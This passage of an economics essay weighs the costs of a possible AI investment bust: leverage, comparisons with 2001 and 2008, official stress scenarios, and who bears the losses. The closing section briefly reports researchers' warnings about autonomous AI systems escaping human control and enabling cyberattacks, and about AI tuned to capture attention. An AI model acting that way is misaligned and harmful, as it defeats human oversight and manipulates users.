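Two bubbles of similar size can therefore do very different amounts of harm, depending on how much debt is involved. The main evidence comes from *Leveraged Bubbles* (2015), in which Jordà, Schularick and Taylor studied share prices, house prices, bank lending and output in 17 rich countries over about 140 years. They counted a bubble when prices rose more than one standard deviation above their long-run trend and then fell by more than 15% within three years.

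They then followed output per person for five years from the start of each recession. They compared recessions after bubbles with ordinary recessions, and separated bubbles with a credit boom, meaning unusually fast growth in bank lending, from those without one. Stock market bubbles without a credit boom did little lasting harm. After stock market bubbles with a credit boom, output per person was roughly 4% lower after five years than after an ordinary recession. After housing bubbles with a credit boom, it was roughly 8% lower.

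A loss of 4% would be about $1.3 trillion a year for the United States, almost twice the first estimate above. But there have been few bubbles of each type, so these averages are imprecise. The method also leaves out booms that faded without a crash. Lending may also have grown fast because of other problems, such as lax regulation, that would have worsened the recession anyway.

It isn't obvious which group AI belongs to, because Jordà, Schularick and Taylor measured bank loans, while AI companies borrow largely from bond investors and private credit funds. They have borrowed quickly, but from a low base. The $1.1 trillion of public debt in the Fed's count is about 3.4% of US output. American mortgage debt grew by about $5 trillion between 2001 and 2007, more than a third of a year's output at the time. Even if private credit doubled the AI figure, the total would be far smaller than the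 mortgage boom.

### Why 2008 was so much worse than 2001

The last two big American crashes fit the pattern. Both destroyed wealth equal to roughly three quarters of a year's output, but the second caused a far deeper recession:

| | 2000–02 | 2007–09 |
|---|---|---|
| What fell | Shares, above all in technology | Houses and shares |
| Loss of value | About $7tn in shares | About $11tn in household wealth |
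| Who had borrowed | Telecom and other companies | Homeowners and banks |
| Fall in US output | Less than 1% | About 4% |
| Unemployment, from start of recession to peak | 4.3% to 6.3% | 5.0% to 10.0% |
| Time for employment to recover | About 4 years | More than 6 years |

In 2000–02, rising house prices made up for part of what households lost on shares. Consumer spending grew in 2001, and the recession happened mainly because companies cut investment. The Federal Reserve also lowered its interest rate from 6.5% to 1.75% within a year, and Congress cut taxes. Many people could refinance their mortgages at lower rates, which left them more to spend.

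When house prices fell in 2007–09, many households had borrowed most of the value of their homes. A family with a $300,000 house and a $270,000 mortgage owes $30,000 more than the house is worth after a 20% fall. It can't easily refinance or move, so it cuts its spending to pay off debt. *Household Balance Sheets, Consumption, and the Economic Slump* (Mian, Rao and Sufi, 2013) found that Americans cut spending by 5–7 cents for each dollar of housing wealth they lost, about twice the usual estimate for shares. People with a lot of debt cut by more.

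Banks had borrowed even more. A bank with $5 of its own money for every $100 of loans is insolvent if those loans lose 5% of their value. Banks that feared this stopped lending even to companies outside the housing industry.

An AI crash would look more like the one in 2001, judging by who has borrowed. Few households have borrowed to buy data centers, and the biggest investors are profitable companies. But the 2001 recession was mild partly because house prices rose and interest rates fell, which might not happen again.

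### What the official scenarios say

The IMF's *Global Economy Shakes Off Tariff Shock Amid Tech-Driven Boom* (2026) describes a scenario from October 2025 in which a moderate fall in AI shares, combined with tighter credit, lowered global growth by 0.4 percentage points. The damage could be greater if companies cut technology investment sharply or AI raised productivity less than expected, with the largest losses in the United States and Asia.

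In the worst of the IMF's three scenarios from October 2026, AI falls short of expectations, or AI companies earn much less than investors hope. American investment and Asian exports fall, share prices crash and the dollar weakens. Global growth in 2028 is up to 1.3 percentage points lower. The IMF did not say how likely this is. This scenario and the earlier one assume different shocks, so the larger loss does not prove that the same crash has become three times as harmful.

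The IMF expects the world economy to grow by 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, according to *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (Lawder, 2026). If growth would otherwise be 3.4% in 2028 too, the worst scenario would reduce it to 2.1%. That would be weaker than in 2001, when the world economy grew by about 2.5%, but much better than in 2009, when it shrank slightly.

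The IMF's number is far larger than the simple estimate for the United States implies. The IMF weights countries by purchasing power, so the United States counts for about 15% of the world economy. A 2.2% fall in American output would therefore lower global growth by only about 0.3 points. Most of the harm in a scenario like the IMF's must come from a bigger American recession, or from the other channels and losses in other countries.

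The ECB and the Bank of England focus more on how trouble could spread. The ECB warned in November that a "shift in the AI narrative" could cause a sudden fall in prices, according to Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026). The Bank of England mainly fears that several problems could strike at once, because AI financing now connects many parts of the financial system and higher interest rates are squeezing households and governments.

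### Could the damage stay contained?

Losses from a fall in AI asset prices are more likely to stay contained if the companies spending the money can absorb them. The largest hyperscalers entered the boom with plenty of cash, according to Atsi Sheth, Moody's chief credit officer. Even a large write-off on data centers would be unlikely to bankrupt a company that also earns tens of billions of dollars a year from advertising, software or online shopping.

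A company that can survive a bust can still cause a bust for others. The quickest way for Meta or Microsoft to protect its finances would be to stop building data centres, which would pass the loss to contractors, chip makers and their workers. Strong companies make a wave of defaults less likely but do little to prevent the fall in investment. The wealth effect depends on their share prices, which can halve even if the companies never miss a debt payment.

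Banks are also in better shape than in 2008. The ECB says euro area banks have ample capital, liquidity and profits, and that a fall in AI assets would not directly cause them material losses. They could still lose money through their links with hedge funds, private credit funds and other lenders. In April 2026 the IMF said the threat to financial stability from an AI slowdown "appears modest currently".

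AI shares fell sharply several times in the autumn of 2026. By late November, the Bank of England had seen some amplification within markets but little spillover between them, and in the sell-off of 4 December most other American shares rose. This suggests that investors can lose a good deal on AI without panicking about everything else, though it doesn't show what would happen after a loss as large as $20 trillion.

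The weakest part of the case is the assumption that central banks would rescue the economy by cutting interest rates, as they did in 2001. As of late 2026, major central banks have been tightening policy and investors expect more rate increases, according to the ECB. Lawder reports that the war in the Middle East has kept oil above $100 a barrel, and the IMF forecasts global inflation of 4.7% for the year. Cutting rates quickly in these conditions may make inflation worse.

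An AI bust would itself reduce inflation, however. Data center builders would stop bidding for electricity, memory chips and electricians, and households would spend less. The Bank of England also thinks that AI investment may be pushing up interest rates around the world by increasing the demand for capital. Central banks would therefore probably cut rates. The danger is that they would cut too late, especially if an oil shortage keeps prices rising after the economy has begun to weaken.

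Governments also have less room to borrow than they had in 2001. The American government had then just run a budget surplus, and its debt to the public was about a third of a year's output. By late 2026 it was about equal to a full year's output. In rich countries as a group, BIS finds that budget deficits, excluding interest and adjusted for the business cycle, have averaged 1.9% of GDP since 2022, up from 1.1% over the previous two decades. Long-term government bond yields in several countries are close to their highest in two decades.

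A government with high debt can still support the economy. In most recessions, frightened investors buy American government bonds, which lowers the government's borrowing costs. But the IMF warned in April that markets could limit stimulus in countries with large deficits. A government that has to pay more to borrow after a crash might cut its spending when cuts would do the most harm.

A repeat of 2008 would require much larger losses among banks or heavily indebted households than the AI boom seems likely to cause directly. A recession like that of 2001 is more plausible, but it could last longer if support comes late. Central banks can cut rates as quickly as they did in 2001 if inflation falls before AI shares crash. If shares crash while central banks are still raising rates, households and companies may get little help in the first months.

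## Who bears the losses

In Caballero's model, the owners of AI capital pay for the correction themselves. In a real bust, the losses would also reach retired teachers, electricity customers in Louisiana and restaurant workers who never bought a share. Losses are easier to defend when the people who bear them chose the risk and were paid for taking it. By that standard, the main groups look like this:

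| Group | Chose the risk? | Paid for it? | When they lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders, staff, venture investors | Yes | Yes, with a share of any success | First |
| Savers in index funds | Partly | Yes, if they bought early | Within hours |
| Private credit funds, junior lenders | Yes | Yes, with high interest | Over months or years |
| Banks and other senior lenders | Yes | Yes, with lower interest | After the junior lenders |
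| Contractors and chip suppliers | Partly | Yes, with boom-time profits and wages | When orders stop |
| Electricity customers | No | Rarely | Over years, through their bills |
| Workers laid off elsewhere | No | No | When spending falls |

### Founders, staff and venture investors

Venture investors usually hold preferred shares, which entitle them to get their money back before founders and staff receive anything. Suppose investors put $10 billion into a lab for a fifth of its shares, and another company later buys the lab for $12 billion. The investors take $10 billion, and everyone else shares the remaining $2 billion. If the price is $8 billion, founders and staff get nothing.

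Employees who hold shares in an AI company may lose their savings and their jobs together if the company fails. They knew this was possible, though, and some have reduced their risk by selling shares. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. The buyers now bear the risk of loss on those shares.

Venture funds mostly invest other people's money. A typical manager charges about 2% a year and takes 20% of any profit, so the manager of a $1 billion fund may collect close to $200 million in fees over ten years even if the investments fail. The endowments and pension funds that invested, whose beneficiaries did not choose the fund, bear the loss. A city usually has to pay a retired teacher the promised pension whatever happens to the pension fund's investments, so it covers a shortfall by raising contributions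 from taxpayers and sometimes from younger teachers.

### Savers who own the whole market

Most American shares belong to rich households. According to the Federal Reserve's 2025 figures, the wealthiest 1% of households owned about half of the shares and mutual funds held by households, and the poorer half of the country owned about 1%. If the $20 trillion loss that Gopinath estimated for a dot-com-size crash fell in proportion to ownership, it would look like this:

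| Households, by wealth | Share of the loss | Total loss | Average per household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 50% | $10tn | $7.4m |
| Next 9% | 37% | $7.4tn | $610,000 |
| Next 40% | 12% | $2.4tn | $44,000 |
| Poorer half | 1% | $0.2tn | $3,000 |

The Fed counts workplace retirement accounts separately, so the table understates what the middle groups would lose. In 2022, about 58% of American households owned some shares, including through retirement accounts. A loss of $44,000 can hurt a couple about to retire more than a loss of $7 million hurts a billionaire.

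Many of these savers never chose to invest in AI. An index fund holds every company in an index in proportion to its market value, so its stake in AI grew as AI shares rose. At the end of 2025, seven companies (Nvidia, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Tesla) made up about 35% of the S&P 500. If all seven lost half their value and the other shares stayed the same, the index would fall by about 17.5%, and a saver with $100,000 in it would lose about $17,500. The seven are only a rough measure of AI exposure, because Apple has spent far less on AI than the others and the list leaves out Broadcom and Oracle.

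Savers who bought years ago received gains that compensated them for this risk, but those who bought in 2026 did not. Index funds can also take on risk from earlier investors. When an index adds a newly listed AI lab, the funds that track it must buy the shares at the market price, even if their managers think it is too high. The ECB's November review included a special feature on the risks from large share listings and this kind of passive investing.

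Savers who hold property funds for safety may be less protected than they think. In *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026), Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School shows that the shares of data center landlords used to fall by around 5% when the stock market fell by 10%, but in recent years have fallen by about as much as the market.

### Which lenders lose first

Lenders lose money only after the owners' stake is gone. Suppose a $100 million data center is funded with $10 million from its owners, a $20 million junior loan and a $70 million senior loan. If it sells for $60 million, the owners and the junior lender lose all the money they put in, and the senior lender loses $10 million. Junior lenders charge more interest because they take losses before senior lenders do.

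Guarantees change this order. At Hyperion, Meta has promised to cover a shortfall in the campus's value up to a limit, so Meta's shareholders, including anyone with an S&P 500 index fund, would bear losses before the bondholders. Although Meta largely guarantees the debt, the bondholders still earn a high return, in effect at the expense of Meta's shareholders. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that Meta could have borrowed in its own name at a rate at least one percentage point lower, and that the difference will cost more than $5 billion over the life of the bonds.

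In Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?*, Stefan Hepp describes a June 2026 deal with more layers. The investment firms Apollo and Blackstone set up a company to raise $35 billion, buy chips and lease them to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, the company sells the chips, and Broadcom, which makes them, has promised to cover a shortfall for the senior lenders. The junior lenders rely on what the chips are worth. Suppose $25 billion of the debt is senior and the chips sell for $12 billion. Broadcom would then owe the senior lenders $13 billion, and the junior lenders would get nothing. Like other chip makers' guarantees, Broadcom's would probably come due when its own sales were weak.

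Hepp counts about $1.07 trillion of AI infrastructure debt:

| Type of debt | Amount |
|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' ordinary bonds | $520bn |
| Loans for particular data centers and projects | $250bn |
| Private credit (his own estimate) | $200bn |
| Infrastructure and asset-backed securities | $60bn |
| Loans secured by chips and similar assets | $35bn |

In Hepp's stress test, AI shares lose $10–14 trillion in value and lenders lose $60–140 billion. The lenders' losses equal 6–13% of the debt, but only about 1% of what shareholders lose. The gap is large because a company can lose half its market value and still pay its interest. The test is illustrative and doesn't estimate how likely such a crash is. It leaves out leases that have not begun, and also supplier guarantees, which Hepp thinks nobody can measure reliably.

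Private credit funds would take the first permanent losses and pass them on to their investors, mainly pension plans and endowments. The next most important group is insurers owned by private equity firms. If one failed, state guarantee schemes would protect most annuity holders up to a limit, often $250,000. Other insurers pay for these schemes, and many states let them deduct some of the cost from their taxes, so taxpayers would share the loss.

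Smaller savers are exposed through business development companies (BDCs), funds that lend to medium-sized businesses and often sell shares to the public. A BIS bulletin, *AI disruption in private credit* (2026), reports that BDCs have lent about $115 billion to software companies, around a fifth of their lending. Many of these borrowers could fail if AI improves and takes their customers, whereas data center loans are at risk if AI disappoints. An AI bust could therefore make some software loans safer, though the borrowers might still struggle to refinance in a crash. Counting all technology lending as a bet on AI would exaggerate what these funds would lose if demand for AI fell.

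It isn't clear how fast lenders' losses would appear. Zhang Tao, who represents the BIS in Asia, thinks the links between lightly regulated funds could make a correction "much faster than previous banking crisis episodes" (Wu, 2026, *How AI boom exposes investors to risk*). Hepp expects private lenders to recognize losses slowly, because they rarely trade their loans and don't depend heavily on short-term funding. Both could be right if shares and traded bonds fell at once and private loans followed over several quarters.

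Slow recognition of losses would affect who bears them. Suppose a fund values its loans at $100 million when they are really worth $80 million. Investors who own a tenth of the fund leave and receive $10 million. The remaining investors have $70 million instead of the $90 million shown on their statements, so they lose 22%. If everyone had shared the loss equally, each investor would have lost 20%. Limits on withdrawals protect the investors who stay but hurt those who need their money.

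### Banks

In November 2026, the Fed reported that the largest American banks have "close to $1 trillion of exposure" to AI finance, according to *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout* (Lichtenberg 2026). The figure is so large because the Fed counted AI finance broadly, including large technology firms, data center developers, companies created to hold AI debt, private credit funds and electric utilities. Strong borrowers that would survive an AI bust owe much of this money.

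The Chicago Fed's *AI tail risk for banks* put large banks' business lending commitments to AI-related companies at about $450 billion in late 2025, of which borrowers had drawn only $150 billion. The undrawn $300 billion may matter more in a crisis, since companies that can't borrow elsewhere tend to draw on their credit lines. Banks then lend more just as the borrower becomes riskier. The BIS notes that banks also provide credit lines to the vehicles that keep AI debt off company balance sheets.

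If banks lost 3% of the full $1 trillion, they would lose $30 billion. JPMorgan Chase alone earned almost twice that in 2025. The Fed also reviews these exposures in its yearly stress test, according to EconoTimes. Bank shareholders would therefore probably absorb the direct losses without help from depositors or the government. High-yield bond funds, life insurers and business development companies (BDCs) hold most of the riskier debt.

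### A test of European insurers and pension funds

The ECB's *Stress in global private credit markets* (Cera, Dieckelmann and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed public test of who would lose from a private credit crisis. It puts the direct exposure of euro area insurers at €211 billion, or 2.3% of their assets, compared with €52 billion (1.4%) for pension funds and €62.5 billion (0.2%) for banks.

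The test has three stages. In the first, 10% of ordinary private loans default and lenders lose half of each defaulted loan, or 5% of the total. In software, 30% of loans default and lenders lose 80% of each, or 24% of the total. In the second stage, software borrowers in two other risky debt markets default at the same rate. In the third, investors panic, shares fall by 30%, and high-yield bonds lose a quarter of their value.

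Banks never lose more than 1.3% of their equity, because their loans are mostly senior. Insurers could lose more than €300 billion (FStech, *Eurozone not systemically vulnerable to private credit risks, ECB says*), or around 4% of their assets (The Portugal Post, 2026). Pension funds could lose 5–6% of their roughly €3.7 trillion in assets. That is about €200 billion, almost four times what they have in private credit.

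Most of this loss comes from the fall in shares and high-yield bonds, which the economists assumed rather than derived from the defaults. The first stage would cost insurers only about €51 billion, even if every private loan they hold were to a software company. The test is therefore better evidence that pension savers are exposed to a stock market crash than that private credit would cause one.

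It also doesn't test an AI bust, since one reason to expect software defaults is that AI might work too well. But a 30% fall in share prices would damage pension funds just as much if disappointment with AI caused it. Insurers and pension funds could probably survive, because their customers can't all demand their money at once. Whether a pension fund's members or their employer would then bear the loss depends on what the fund has promised.

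### Contractors and exporters

Construction firms and chip suppliers mostly lose future business but keep what they earned in the boom. An electrician who was well paid for three years of data center work has gained even if the next job pays less. A company that borrowed to expand its workshop is worse off because it still owes the money after the orders stop. If a developer goes bankrupt, contractors may also wait months to be paid, though in many places they have a legal claim on the building.

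The same holds for exporting countries. Chip makers there chose to build new factories, and their workers shared in the boom, but a hairdresser near a Taiwanese chip plant could lose customers without ever having earned more from it. If Asian suppliers lost the $110 billion in orders estimated earlier, their shareholders would bear the lost profits, and staff and local businesses would bear much of the rest.

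### Power plants for a data center that may leave

Electricity customers with no stake in a data center can end up paying for its power supply. Utilities generally recover the cost of plants and lines from their customers over several decades, plus a return for shareholders. If the data center closes early or never opens, the other customers may have to pay for the plants and lines that can't be used.

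Hyperion again shows how this could happen. In August 2025, Louisiana's regulators let the utility Entergy build three gas plants, mainly to serve Meta's campus, at a cost of about $3.2 billion. Meta agreed to buy power for 15 years, but such plants typically last 30 years or more. If Entergy recovered the cost evenly over 30 years and Meta left after 15, about $1.6 billion would still have to be recovered. That averages around $1,450 for each of Entergy's roughly 1.1 million customers in the state, or $8 a month for the next 15 years, before adding the utility's return. Homes would pay less than this average and factories more. Customers would also share the cost of a new transmission line, estimated at $550 million.

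Customers would not necessarily lose all of that money, because the plants could replace older ones or serve new factories, and Meta's contract includes minimum payments and a charge for leaving early. Meta has committed to the electricity for longer than to the buildings, since it can end its first lease in 2033. The risk to customers is that nobody will need the plants after the contract ends.

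Ohio's regulators have tried to reduce a different risk, that utilities build for data centers that never come. Under rules approved in July 2025, a large new data center served by the utility AEP Ohio has to:

- pay for at least 85% of the capacity it has reserved, even if it uses less;
- keep this commitment for up to 12 years, including a four-year period to build up its use;
- show that it can afford the payments;
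- pay an exit fee if it cancels.

Under AEP Ohio's new terms, a company that reserves 100 megawatts and uses 20 pays for 85. Within months, requests to connect to the utility's network dropped from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Some of the missing projects may have moved to states with easier terms, so the drop doesn't prove that all of them were speculative. But many developers would evidently reserve power only while it was cheap to do so.

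Such terms work only if the company that signs them can pay. An exit fee from a developer's subsidiary is worth little if the subsidiary is bankrupt, so regulators ask for proof of funds or collateral. The Ohio rules cover local wires but not the regional market in which utilities pay power plants to be available. That market serves 13 states, and its independent monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the market's $14.7 billion bill for 2025–26 to existing and expected data centers. Customers pay that money even if some of the expected data centers never open.

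State and local governments share the risk through taxes. Virginia's sales tax exemption for data center equipment cost the state about $930 million in the 2023 fiscal year. Yet Loudoun County, Virginia, gets more than a third of its general budget from data centers, largely through a yearly tax on computer equipment, and this has lowered residents' property taxes. But the equipment loses value quickly, so the county needs owners to keep replacing it to maintain that revenue.

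### Workers outside the industry

People who lose jobs in shops, restaurants and factories unrelated to AI have the strongest complaint. In November 2025, investors and bankers surveyed by the Fed warned that a turn in sentiment against AI could deepen a slowdown in the labor market, according to ABA Banking Journal (2025). Based on the estimate by Chodorow-Reich and colleagues, a 20% fall in share prices could eliminate the equivalent of 1.1 million American jobs if the central bank did nothing.

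A laid-off worker can lose much more than the pay missed while out of work. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter (2011) followed American men who lost steady jobs in mass layoffs. Over the next 20 years, these men lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their previous earnings if the unemployment rate was below 6% when they were laid off, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%. For someone earning $60,000 a year, the loss would be $84,000 in the first case and $168,000 in the second. The average household in the poorer half would lose about $3,000 on its shares in the $20 trillion crash, so its main risk from an AI bust is losing a job.

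The men in the study had worked for the same employer for at least three years, so a young waiter who changes jobs often would probably lose less. Unemployment benefits would cover some of the loss, but in most American states they last no more than 26 weeks.

### Would governments rescue AI companies?

On 5 November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested at a Wall Street Journal event that a government guarantee could make it cheaper to finance AI chips. She withdrew the suggestion within hours, and chief executive Sam Altman said that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers. The next day David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He reasoned that the United States had at least five major frontier labs, so if one failed, others would take its place.

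If a single lab fails, its rivals can take over, which is a good argument against rescuing it. The argument is weaker if low demand hits all five labs at once, because the rivals would be unable to take over. Officials have good reason to rule out a rescue in advance, since companies take fewer risks if they don't expect one, but they also have a strong reason to change their minds in a crisis. In 2008–09 the American government put about $80 billion into the car industry and got back all but roughly $10 billion.

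American law gives little guidance on whether the government would rescue an AI lab. Congress told the Financial Stability Oversight Council to end expectations that the government will rescue large banks and other financial companies, a purpose the council restates in its *2025 Annual Report* (2025). AI labs are not financial companies, and that mandate does not stop Congress from helping one that it considers vital to national security.

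A general bond-buying program could also help AI companies, even if nobody called it an AI rescue. In March 2020 the Federal Reserve announced that it would buy corporate bonds, and borrowing costs fell weeks before it bought any. It later bought bonds issued by companies as financially strong as Apple. AI builders now issue a large share of the bonds from companies with good credit ratings, so a similar program would help them more than almost anyone else. Smaller developers and labs without such ratings would benefit less.

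Taxpayers already share some of the risk. Since 2025, American companies have again been able to deduct the full cost of chips and servers from taxable profit in the first year. If a profitable company spends $10 billion on equipment that turns out to be worthless, the deduction saves it $2.1 billion at the 21% tax rate, so its shareholders lose $7.9 billion and the government loses $2.1 billion. If the equipment makes money, the government taxes that income, so it shares the gains as well as the losses. A lab with no taxable profit doesn't benefit from the deduction until it has profit to tax.

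Other support is more direct. In August 2025 the government took a stake of about 10% in the chip maker Intel, mostly by converting grants into shares. In November it lent $1 billion to restart a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island, which will sell its power to Microsoft. OpenAI also asked the government in October to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to data centers and servers. Such measures lower the cost of building before a bust, when it is still unclear who will need help.

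### Who gains from a bust

Some people gain before the crash. Founders and early investors who sell at high prices keep the proceeds, and users get products below cost, as GitHub Copilot's early subscribers did. These subsidies end when investors stop funding them, but users don't have to repay them.

Buyers with cash can gain after a bust by acquiring assets at a discount. When the fiber company Global Crossing went bankrupt in 2002, it listed assets of $22 billion. The next year a Singaporean company, ST Telemedia, bought a 61.5% stake for $250 million. Governments, foreign investors and hyperscalers with large profits from other businesses could buy failed data centers in the same way. Universities and startups that rent chips would gain from lower rental prices, and they might try research that is too expensive at 2026 prices.

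Many of the winners would also lose money. A bank that uses AI to check documents might save on computing but lose on a loan to a developer. A 30-year-old with a retirement account would see its value drop but could then buy shares cheaply for another 35 years, while a 64-year-old with the same fund would have little time to benefit. Households might pay less for electricity and memory chips once data center builders stopped competing for them.

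Workers who lose their jobs would share these gains only as consumers. If cheaper AI services saved a household $20 a month, the savings would take 350 years to make up for an $84,000 loss of earnings. The bust could still produce a gain on average if hundreds of millions of people saved that much and relatively few lost their jobs, but no mechanism exists for the first group to compensate the second.

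Van Nieuwerburgh argues that households can also lose out if AI succeeds. Those that own AI shares are partly protected if AI takes their jobs, because their investments should do well. Households without shares lack that protection, and they can still lose their jobs if AI fails and a recession follows.

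## How the verdict changes with exposure, and what policy can change

The further a bust's losses spread beyond the investors who chose the risk, the more a boom has to produce to be worthwhile. *In Search of the AI Bubble's Economic Fundamentals* (2025), by the venture investor and Cambridge economist William Janeway, sorts bubbles by two features that help predict how far losses will spread, "focus and locus". Focus is what investors are buying and whether it could make the whole economy more productive. Locus is whether the speculation is in share markets or in the credit system.

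Where a bubble forms matters because some investors borrow far more than others. In an interview for Lessin's *Bitcoins, Unicorns, and Why All Bubbles Aren’t Created Equal* (2018), Janeway said that investors in traded shares and bonds borrow at most about one dollar for each dollar of their own, while banks in 2007 reported borrowing 30 dollars or more. At 30 to one, a fall of just over 3% in the value of the assets wipes out the borrower's own money.

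| | Mostly in share markets | Mostly in the credit system |
|---|---|---|
| Could raise productivity | Internet boom of the 1990s | Telecom bonds, a smaller part of the same boom |
| Unlikely to raise productivity | Cryptocurrencies | Housing boom of the 2000s |

The internet boom built networks and tested business models, mostly with shareholders' money, and ordinary interest rate cuts contained the damage. The housing boom left abandoned houses and insolvent banks. Homes are useful, but an extra house in an empty suburb doesn't make anyone else more productive.

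AI doesn't fit into one box:

| Part of the AI boom | What investors buy | Where the speculation sits |
|---|---|---|
| Shares of chip makers and hyperscalers | Claims on profitable businesses | Share markets, partly with borrowed money |
| Stakes in labs and startups | Research, models and products | Private share deals |
| Data centers built out of profits | Buildings, power and chips | Company shareholders |
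| Data centers built with bonds and private credit | Buildings, power and chips | Credit, mostly outside banks |
| Loans secured by chips | Equipment that ages quickly | Credit, often with a supplier's guarantee |

Most of this resembles the 1990s, but companies are funding more of the boom with debt. According to Chicago Booth, the five big hyperscalers issued about $120 billion of bonds in 2025, up from an average of $28 billion a year from 2020 to 2024, and passed the 2025 total in the first half of 2026. BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) reports that corporate bonds have been their main source of outside money. This is less dangerous than the bank borrowing of 2007 because bondholders can't demand their money back overnight.

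VoxEU's *Of AI bubbles and crashes* uses the same distinction to argue that policymakers have little reason to worry about an innovation bubble financed by shareholders, even if losses are large, unless the boom encourages risk-taking elsewhere or depends on bank credit. That seems right for a boom of ordinary size. But American households own so many shares that a crash could cut their spending by hundreds of billions of dollars a year even if no borrower defaulted, so the size of the boom matters as well as its focus and locus.

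The economist Brad DeLong thinks Janeway's account is good but greatly oversimplified. In *Bubbles, Productive & Unproductive; Builders; & Bots*, he adds that dominant technology companies are investing to protect their existing profits, which makes the boom larger and its investors poorer but may leave users with more. An asset can be productive even if society didn't need the last $100 billion of it.

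### A simple balance

To answer that question, we can add up what the boom gives and takes:

net gain = spillovers − wasted resources − output lost elsewhere

Here, wasted resources are the money investors spent on projects and never got back. Spillovers are the benefits everyone else gained from those projects, including cheap computing power and new knowledge. Neither includes falls in share prices, which are partly transfers.

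In a small hypothetical boom, venture investors lose $50 billion on failed startups, but other people gain $60 billion from what the startups learned. In a large one, investors lose $1 trillion and others gain $1.2 trillion. The large boom is as useful per dollar as the small one, and its net gain is $200 billion. But a recession follows the large boom. For two years, output in a $30 trillion economy is 2% lower than it would have been, a loss of $600 billion a year.

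| | Small boom | Large boom, no recession | Large boom, recession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spillovers | $60bn | $1,200bn | $1,200bn |
| Wasted resources | −$50bn | −$1,000bn | −$1,000bn |
| Output lost elsewhere | $0 | $0 | −$1,200bn |
| Net gain | +$10bn | +$200bn | −$1,000bn |

The large boom breaks even if the lost output totals $200 billion, or 0.67% of one year's output. Spread over two years, that is a loss of 0.33% a year, which would be hard to notice in the statistics. The earlier rough estimate for a crash in AI shares combined with a halving of AI capital spending was a loss of $693 billion in a single year, more than three times the break-even amount.

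The recession isn't certain, though. If its probability is p, the expected gain is $200 billion − p × $1,200 billion, which reaches zero when p is one in six. The boom is therefore worth welcoming if the chance of such a recession is 10% but not if it is 25%, even with the same expectations about what AI will do.

Spillovers are also worth less if they arrive late. Work on the first American railroad began in 1828, but Janeway dates its "killer app", mail-order retail, to 1872. Edison opened his first power station in 1882, but factories got most of the productivity gain from electricity in the 1930s. If the spillovers are worth $1.2 trillion when they start immediately, a ten-year delay at a 5% discount rate cuts their value to about $740 billion. The large boom then loses $260 billion even without a recession.

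### Why the damage can grow faster than the boom

Lenders and households can absorb small losses, but beyond that point the damage can grow faster than the losses. If lenders could absorb $150 billion of losses before cutting back, and then withdrew $10 of loans for every further dollar they lost, a $100 billion loss would not reduce lending. A $200 billion loss would reduce it by $500 billion, and a $400 billion loss would reduce it by $2.5 trillion, five times as much for twice the loss.

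Large busts also leave fewer buyers for failed companies' assets, and central banks may be unable to cut rates enough to offset a large fall in spending.

Spillovers probably grow more slowly than spending, because labs duplicate some of each other's work and later investment tends to fund worse projects, as it did with British railways in the 1860s.

The spillovers are the least certain number in the calculation. We know roughly what companies have spent and promised, but nobody has measured how much an extra dollar of AI investment benefits other people, or how much of that benefit they would have had a few years later anyway. The chance of a recession is also a guess, since there have been few comparable busts. And the calculation counts a dollar saved on software the same as a dollar of wages lost by a laid-off waiter, which many people would reject.

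### What the boom takes from other uses

A boom that employs idle people adds to output while it lasts, and that gain should be counted too. In 2026, however, few resources were idle. *What a wobbling stock market means for Fed rate hikes* (Irwin, 2026) describes an overheated American economy whose inflation has been above the Federal Reserve's 2% target for nearly six years. In such an economy, AI builders mostly get workers and materials by outbidding other employers and buyers, which economists call crowding out.

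BIS reports growing shortages of electricity, advanced chips and grid equipment. Storm also lists the grid, the construction industry and the supply of skilled workers as limits on the buildout. This claim is better supported than his claim that models had nearly stopped improving, which has not held up. Memory is also in short supply. In December 2025 the chip maker Micron said it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand so that it could supply larger customers.

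This cost is easy to count twice. If a data center builder pays an electrician $100,000 for a year's work that a hospital would otherwise have bought, the $100,000 already reflects roughly what the hospital gave up. Higher electricity and memory prices are partly transfers, because the sellers gain what the buyers lose. But the builder's costs don't include the benefits the displaced project would have had for other people. A researcher who leaves a university for an AI lab may stop publishing, and a biotech fund that can't raise money may not finance a drug trial that others would have learned from.

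Such losses could change the result. If the same money and people would have produced $300 billion of spillovers elsewhere, the large boom's real contribution drops from $1.2 trillion to $900 billion, and the boom loses $100 billion even before any recession. Nobody has a good estimate of these forgone spillovers. Venture funding was already concentrated before the AI boom. Janeway and colleagues note that for four decades, most of it in the United States went to information technology and biotechnology. Some of the displaced money would therefore have gone to other software companies, whose spillovers may be no larger than AI's.

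If the central bank responds to the boom with higher interest rates, capital gets more expensive for everyone. A family that postpones buying a house because mortgage rates have risen gives up something so that others can build data centers. *Warsh touts US economic resilience, keeps coy on next rate move* (Almazora, 2026) reports that Fed chair Kevin Warsh linked the surge in AI investment to inflation pressure in October. Warsh also expects AI to hold prices down eventually, but *Warsh's AI optimism may box him in at the Fed* (Levin, 2026) calls that a long-run bet at a time when AI is clearly adding to inflation.

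### When spillovers are harmful

All the sums so far rest on the assumption that AI spillovers are good on balance. Some AI researchers think that faster progress at the frontier could make them negative. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues warned that companies were racing to build systems that pursue goals on their own, though no one yet knew how to control such systems reliably. They feared large-scale cyberattacks, biological weapons and an irreversible loss of human control. They estimated that only 1–3% of AI publications were about safety, and asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on it. On this view, abundant capital increases the risks by speeding up capabilities more than safety.

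Some harms are less speculative. The BIS warns that frontier models make cyberattacks cheaper and faster and can find and exploit weaknesses on a large scale. DeLong worries that companies will tune conversational AI to capture attention, as they did with news feeds.

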